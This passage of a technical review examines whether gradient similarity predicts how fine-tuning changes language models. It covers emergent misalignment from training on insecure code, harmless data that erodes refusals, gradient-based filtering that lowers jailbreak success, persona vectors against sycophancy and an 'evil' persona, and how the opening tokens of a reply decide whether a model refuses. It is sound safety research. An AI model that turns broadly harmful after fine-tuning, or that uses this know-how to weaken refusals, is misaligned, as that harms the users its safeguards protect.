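The leave-one-out tests in *dattri-LLM* support the second objection. A method that follows Adam's steps predicted the results of retraining better than EK-FAC, which uses the classical formula. That formula assumes training to convergence, so part of its failure may come from that assumption rather than from the use of gradients. Linear datamodeling scores have also been modest for GPT2-small and close to zero for Pythia-160M, where training noise would have kept even a perfect method's score low.

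Predicting the effect of a whole group of examples seems easier. Nayak and colleagues divided the Tulu V2 pool into ten groups by similarity to the target, took 500 examples from each, and trained Llama 2 7B separately on each set. When LESS measured the similarity, closer groups consistently gave a lower loss on the target examples. When hidden states or text embeddings were used instead, the relationship was weak or inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with output-layer gradients and found an average rank correlation of 0.86. This is the strongest evidence here that gradient scores can predict the effects of training in a model of this size, although LESS uses no inverse curvature matrix and so is not a classical influence function.

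The same experiment gives some support to the third objection. In the group closest to the target, selecting data by text embeddings led to a much higher loss than LESS but better benchmark scores on four of the five tasks. Selecting by gradient similarity did find data that lowered the loss, but training on that data did not produce the most capable model.

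## What gradient similarity says about model behaviour

Researchers also compare gradients to explain or predict changes in behaviour, for example when a model that refused harmful requests starts to answer them after fine-tuning on harmless data. Some of these predictions have succeeded and others have failed. Prediction is difficult partly because two models can give identical outputs and still have different gradients.

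### Identical models with different gradients

Each head in an attention layer computes how much information one token takes from another. One weight matrix turns a token into a query vector, and another turns it into a key vector. The head's attention scores depend on these matrices only through the inner products of queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by a nonzero constant c and dividing the key weights by c leaves every inner product the same, so the model's outputs don't change. A change to the weights that leaves the outputs the same is called a reparameterisation.

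The rewriting does change the gradients. Adding δ to a rewritten query weight has the same effect as adding δ/c to the original, so the derivative is c times smaller. For key weights it is c times larger.

Suppose two examples each have non-zero gradients for only the same two of an attention head's weights, one query weight and one key weight. The first example's gradient is (1, 1) and the second's is (1, −1).

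| c | First gradient | Second gradient | Cosine | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√3 | (1.73, 0.58) | (1.73, −0.58) | 0.8 | 1.22 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| √3 | (0.58, 1.73) | (0.58, −1.73) | −0.8 | 1.22 |

In the last row, the inner product is 1/3 − 3 = −2.67 and each squared length is 1/3 + 3 = 3.33, so the cosine is −0.8. The two coordinates hold 10% and 90% of the energy, so the participation ratio is 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.81), or 1.22. Perpendicular gradients can therefore become similar or opposed, and a flat spectrum can become concentrated, while the model still computes the same function.

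Some comparisons are less sensitive to rescaling, which changes only how much the query and key parts count towards the total. The weighting decides the result here because the query parts point in the same direction and the key parts point in opposite directions. If both parts had a cosine of 0.5, the overall cosine would be 0.5 for every c.

The inner product also still correctly predicts the effect of the next training step. With the original weights, a small gradient descent step on the first example leaves the second example's loss unchanged to first order. With c = √3, the same step raises it by 2.67 times the step size. Both predictions are correct because gradient descent depends on how the model is parameterized. Two models can therefore behave identically now but learn differently from the same example. This makes a cosine better evidence of how a particular set of weights will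 respond to training than of what the model has already learned.

An inverse curvature matrix can remove the dependence on rescaling. If the curvature matrix is the sum of the two gradients' outer products and λ is 0, the influence score between the examples is 0 in every row of the table. Setting λ to 2 adds the same constant to every direction regardless of the rescaling, so the score is 0 for the original weights but −0.25 for c = √3.

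### Rankings of attention heads

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how much this matters for decisions based on gradients. Pruning, for example, removes the parts of a model that seem least important. A simple rule ranks attention heads by the length of their gradients and removes those with the shortest.

Kim rescaled the heads of trained text classifiers, checked that no prediction changed, and ranked the heads by importance again. In the median of 66 audits, two of the top three heads changed. The rescaling also changed which examples had gradients over the length limit in the clipping step of private training. This affected a median of 21% of examples and at most 50%.

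The largest effect in 14 such audits came from an ELECTRA model fine-tuned on SST-2. Kim pruned 22 heads from each of two versions of the model that had made identical predictions. The two sets of pruned heads differed in only four heads, but the version with the original weights then scored 50.92%, about chance, while the other scored 94.84%. A mild rescaling also produced an 18-point gap on the paraphrase task MRPC.

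Kim also proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, provided that their query and key gradients are not zero. There are several remedies:

- Rescale each pair of matrices to equal size before computing gradients.
- Multiply the length of each gradient by the length of the weights it belongs to, so that c cancels.
- Switch off one head at a time and measure how the outputs change, which avoids gradients altogether.

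Each remedy selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. For products of two matrices, such as LoRA's BA, Kim gives another score that stays the same under any invertible mixing of the factors' shared dimensions. However, a consistent ranking isn't necessarily useful, and pruning the heads that a balanced ranking selects can still damage a model.

Ordinary models may need little correction. Kim found that balancing the paired matrices in eight public checkpoints required factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. The two-weight example is unusually sensitive to rescaling, and factors of that size would change its cosine from 0 to a value between −0.15 and 0.34. Compression can create larger imbalances, because some methods rescale paired weights to make them easier to store at low precision.

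The audits cover the lengths and rankings of gradients for parts of a model, but not the cosines between the gradients of different training examples. The two-weight calculation therefore extends the argument beyond the cases Kim tested. The effect of rescaling on the similarity of real per-example gradients has not been measured.

### Gradients and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The same code did not have this effect when the prompts presented it as educational material. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* links this difference to the two datasets' gradients, which are often perpendicular or opposed, as described earlier.

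The paper takes this as a sign that the model responds to the intent expressed in the prompt. It argues that the insecure examples erode earlier safety training, but does not treat the gradient comparison alone as proof of the cause.

The comparison subtracts the average gradient first, which shows how the datasets differ but can make mostly similar gradients look opposed. If every insecure example has the gradient (10, 1) and every educational example has (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98, and training on either dataset moves the weights in nearly the same direction. Subtracting an average over equal numbers of both leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Any consistent difference between prompts may separate the gradients, so a useful control would be a change of wording that doesn't affect behaviour.

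In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They collected harmful answers from models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and computed the gradients of those answers. They then tested whether the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples were more similar to the harmful answers' gradients than those of 6,000 closely matched secure examples were.

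The table shows the probability that a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one. A value of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Before training on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

In the misaligned Mistral model, the gradients of code and harmful conversation overlap enough to identify most of the data responsible, even though the two have little text in common. This could help someone investigate a model that is already misaligned. However, the misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, which could account for some of the separation between the two.

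The method failed as a forecast because the gradients of the original models barely distinguished insecure from secure code, and for Mistral the slight difference was in the wrong direction. Yet *Re-Emergent Misalignment* found a clear separation between the insecure and educational prompts for one of these same models, the original Qwen, so gradients can evidently separate two datasets without indicating which one will cause harm.

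The signal did not always carry over between models. The misaligned Mistral model separated insecure from secure code well when the harmful answers came from Qwen (0.832). When the misaligned Qwen model was used with harmful answers from Mistral, the value was 0.247, so secure code usually looked more similar to the harmful answers than insecure code did.

### Filtering data to preserve safety

In the clearest practical success, from the same paper, Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, with those of 43,469 unsafe answers. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers and trained three models on the rest. To save computation, they took the gradients from a separate 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, used only its last four blocks, and stored a rank-one summary of each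 projected layer gradient, as in LoRIF. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight GPUs.

The table shows how often an automated attack got each trained model to comply with a harmful request, averaged over three runs. The comparison filter removed the 20% of examples that a language model rated least safe.

| Model | No filter | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
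|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter also gave the lowest success rates for a second attack, which spreads a request over several turns. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. For Llama, the reduction in the first attack's success is about five standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gradients came from a small model that had not been fine-tuned on Tulu 3, so the filtering result tests a prediction about other models, unlike the comparison with insecure code.

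The benefit depends on how much data the filter removes. For Llama, success fell from 38% with no filter to 35% after removing 5% of the data, 34% after 10% and 30% after 20%, but rose to 39% after 40%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the language-model filter starts to remove data that supports safety when it removes a large share of the data. The gradient filter may have the same problem.

The gradient filter removed about 40% of the examples from two sources of safety-related prompts, twice the overall rate. It removed a one-sentence refusal of an illegal request but kept a longer refusal that redirected the user. Gradient similarity may therefore depend partly on the topic or form of an exchange. The filter was also more likely to remove simple coding tasks and solutions containing error messages from failed code. Reddy and colleagues describe these patterns as suggestive because they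 did not remove each kind of example separately and retrain.

### Low-conflict data can still weaken refusals

If gradients resembling those of harmful data cause the loss of safety, choosing data without them should prevent it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 harmless examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca. They chose the examples either at random or for low "gradient conflict" with safety. They ranked examples by conflict in two ways, using cosine similarity to the gradient of explicitly harmful training data and another published gradient-based method.

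They also tested two versions with extra safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered, averaged over two runs.

| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | 100 low-conflict, first ranking | 100 low-conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
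| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Low-conflict data did less damage in five of the six comparisons. With the first ranking, it reduced the damage by an average of 20 percentage points, so the gradients contained useful information. But even with the best selection, the model answered more than half of the harmful requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it to occur.

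The training method mattered more than the selection of examples. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the three models answered only 2.4%, 24.5% and 11.0% of the harmful requests. Full fine-tuning also damaged general ability, lowering the standard model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly argues that claims about which data misalign a model often overlook simple settings such as the learning rate. A cosine computed before training does not depend on the learning rate or the number of steps.

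Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility to low-rank structure. They computed per-example gradients for 100 refusals and 100 answers to science questions, and compared how the energy was spread over the leading 64 directions. The top direction held 49% of this energy for refusals and 27% for science answers. This is direct evidence that gradients of similar fine-tuning examples share directions. The refusals may overlap more because they use similar wording, so the result doesn't show that safety as a whole occupies a small part of the weights.

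### Drift from a perpendicular start

Fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken safety even when its gradient starts out perpendicular to the directions in which weight changes most affect safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the weights can still drift into those directions, because the gradient turns as the weights move.

Two weights are enough to show how. Let the fine-tuning loss be

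L(x, y) = −x − xy,

and let the loss of safety be 50y², so that only y matters for safety. At the starting point (0, 0), the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), which has no component along y. Gradient descent first increases x. Once x is positive, the slope along y is −x, so y starts to increase too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2.

At t = 0.1, the displacement y is 0.005 and the loss of safety is 0.00125. At t = 0.2, y is 0.02 and the loss of safety is 0.02. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies y by 4 and the loss of safety by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound with this fourth-power growth for the early part of training. If the gradient had a component along y from the start, the loss of safety would grow with the square of the training time and appear sooner.

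The theorem requires a sufficiently strong interaction between the fine-tuning loss and the sensitive directions, which the xy term provides in the example. Springer and colleagues did not measure this interaction in a language model, because doing so takes too much computation. They also assume that the starting model is already optimal for safety. The theory could therefore explain why models trained on low-conflict data become less safe, but it doesn't establish that this is the cause.

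Their experiments test a simpler quantity. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score from the total weight change ΔW, roughly

ΔW · F ΔW,

where F is a curvature matrix computed from 100 safe answers. Under full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets that made the models more harmful from the benign ones. It missed one set of Alpaca examples that had been selected for gradients similar to harmful data. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship.

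Springer and colleagues describe the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but the formula requires the weight change from a completed run. The score can therefore flag a trained model before anyone tests its answers, but it can't flag a dataset before training. It also grows with the square of the size of the weight change, so a longer run or a higher learning rate can raise it even if the direction of the weight change stays the same.

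### Predicting whether a defence carries over

Gradient cosines have predicted the outcome of some training runs in advance. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data. One of them, preventative steering, uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's hidden states associated with the trait. Developers add the vector to the hidden states during training and remove it afterwards. With the vector present, fitting the data depends less on building the trait into the weights.

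Like Bell, Grant and colleagues measured gradients with respect to a hidden state rather than the weights. A positive cosine between the training signal and a persona vector means that training pushes the hidden state towards the trait the vector represents, and a negative cosine means that training pushes it away.

One experiment tested whether a vector for one trait could protect against another. Before training, the vector for an "evil" persona made the cosine negative for both that persona and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. The sycophancy vector made it negative only for sycophancy. This predicts that the "evil" vector will protect against both traits and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

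The training runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed. The table shows trait scores from 0 to 100, as rated by a language model.

| Trait in the training data | No defence | Vector for the same trait | Vector for the other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" persona | 91.7 | 44.5 | 81.4 |
| Sycophancy | 94.1 | 56.2 | 59.2 |

The vector for the other trait needed more than three times the strength to achieve the protection in the last row. Still, the cosines predicted an asymmetry that would have been hard to guess from the traits' names, although the test was small because it covered only two traits.

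The size of the change in the cosine poorly predicted how well a defence worked. For hallucination, steering changed the cosine strongly but lowered the trait score only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama 3.1 8B, a defence that adds a prompt instead of a vector changed the cosine less than steering but left an "evil" persona score of 0.9, compared with 55.8 for steering.

Changing the gradients during training gives evidence about cause. When Grant and colleagues forced the gradient component along the persona vector to push away from the trait, the trait score after one epoch fell from 90.0 to 0.5. When they deleted the component instead, the score was 89.6. Pushing against the trait along this vector can therefore prevent it, but the model can acquire the trait without a push along the vector.

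*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a similar contrast between hidden states and weights. It identified a small subspace of a model's hidden states before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing this subspace from the hidden states throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while applying the same projection to the weight gradient only reduced it to 26.6%. The paper also reports that the first gradient step is linked to broad misalignment, more strongly when the data express worse intent. An early gradient can therefore be a sign of misalignment even when editing gradients doesn't prevent it.

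These signals can be very faint. Without a defence, the average cosine with the "evil" persona vector was 0.012. A component of that size holds about 0.015% of a gradient's squared length, so a compressed gradient could keep 99.9% of the squared length and still lose that component entirely.

### Forecasting a whole fine-tuning run

Gradient measurements may be more useful when combined with information about the training run. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's benchmark score from the first 100 steps of fine-tuning and a description of the dataset. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the score from 24 features, including dataset size, the amount of repetition, how fast the loss falls, and gradient consistency, which reflects how well successive updates agree.

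They collected more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and held out 370 of them to test the method. Its typical error in predicting MMLU accuracy was 1.47 percentage points, and 95% of the predictions were within three points. It was more accurate than extrapolating the loss from the same 100 steps.

The result supports the combination of features but provides little evidence about gradient consistency alone. Gradient consistency passed a selection process that started with more than 50 candidates and dropped those whose rank correlation with the final score was below 0.2. This suggests it carries some information, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak.

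The method also avoids some of the problems with comparing gradients at a single point. Its measurements come from 100 real steps with the planned run's learning rate and other settings, which a cosine at the starting weights leaves out. But it needs a large collection of completed runs to learn from. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also a narrower target than behaviour in open conversation.

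### Token losses and sampled answers

Most gradient comparisons use the loss on a fixed answer, averaged over its tokens. When deployed, a model generates its own answer one token at a time, and each token affects those that follow. A small change in the average loss can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request if and only if its reply begins with "Sorry", which happens 90% of the time. Fine-tuning lowers this probability to 40% and changes nothing else. The loss on the first token of a refusal rises by ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81. Averaged over a refusal of 100 tokens, the increase is only 0.008, yet the model refuses less than half as often. If the model always chose the most likely token, a fall from 51% to 49% could make it comply instead of refusing, while raising the average loss by 0.0004.

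Guo and colleagues found evidence that the opening words of a reply strongly affect whether a model answers harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the Llama model with the most safety training answered 59.6% of harmful requests. When they made every reply start with a short refusal phrase, without changing the weights, the figure fell to 2.1%. In the model with 256 extra safety examples, it fell from 85.7% to 34.8%.

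A gradient averaged over a long answer may give these decisive tokens little weight. Comparing gradients for only the first few tokens would address this but could miss harm that appears later in an answer. Reddy and colleagues' filter worked on whole documents, so averaging doesn't always hide the signal.

### Small perturbations early in training

Even an accurate prediction of the next step may not be enough to predict where a run ends. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on the same examples in the same order, but slightly changed the weights of one network in each pair. Some of the changes imitated one extra training step on a random batch, which is close to the effect of adding data. Because everything else was the same, any later difference between the two networks came from that change.

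Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight early in training from random weights was enough to lead two networks to different solutions. This sensitivity decreased rapidly as training continued. To test whether the solutions differed, they moved in a straight line from one trained network's weights to the other's and measured the loss along the way. A rise in the middle means that the two networks are in separate low-loss regions.

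In fine-tuning, it is more plausible that gradients at the start contain information about the end, because pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and additional pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

Networks that end in different regions can still behave similarly. The networks in these experiments reached similar training and test performance, so an average score might be predictable even when the final weights are not. Predicting the answer to one prompt is harder, because two models with the same average accuracy can disagree on individual questions.
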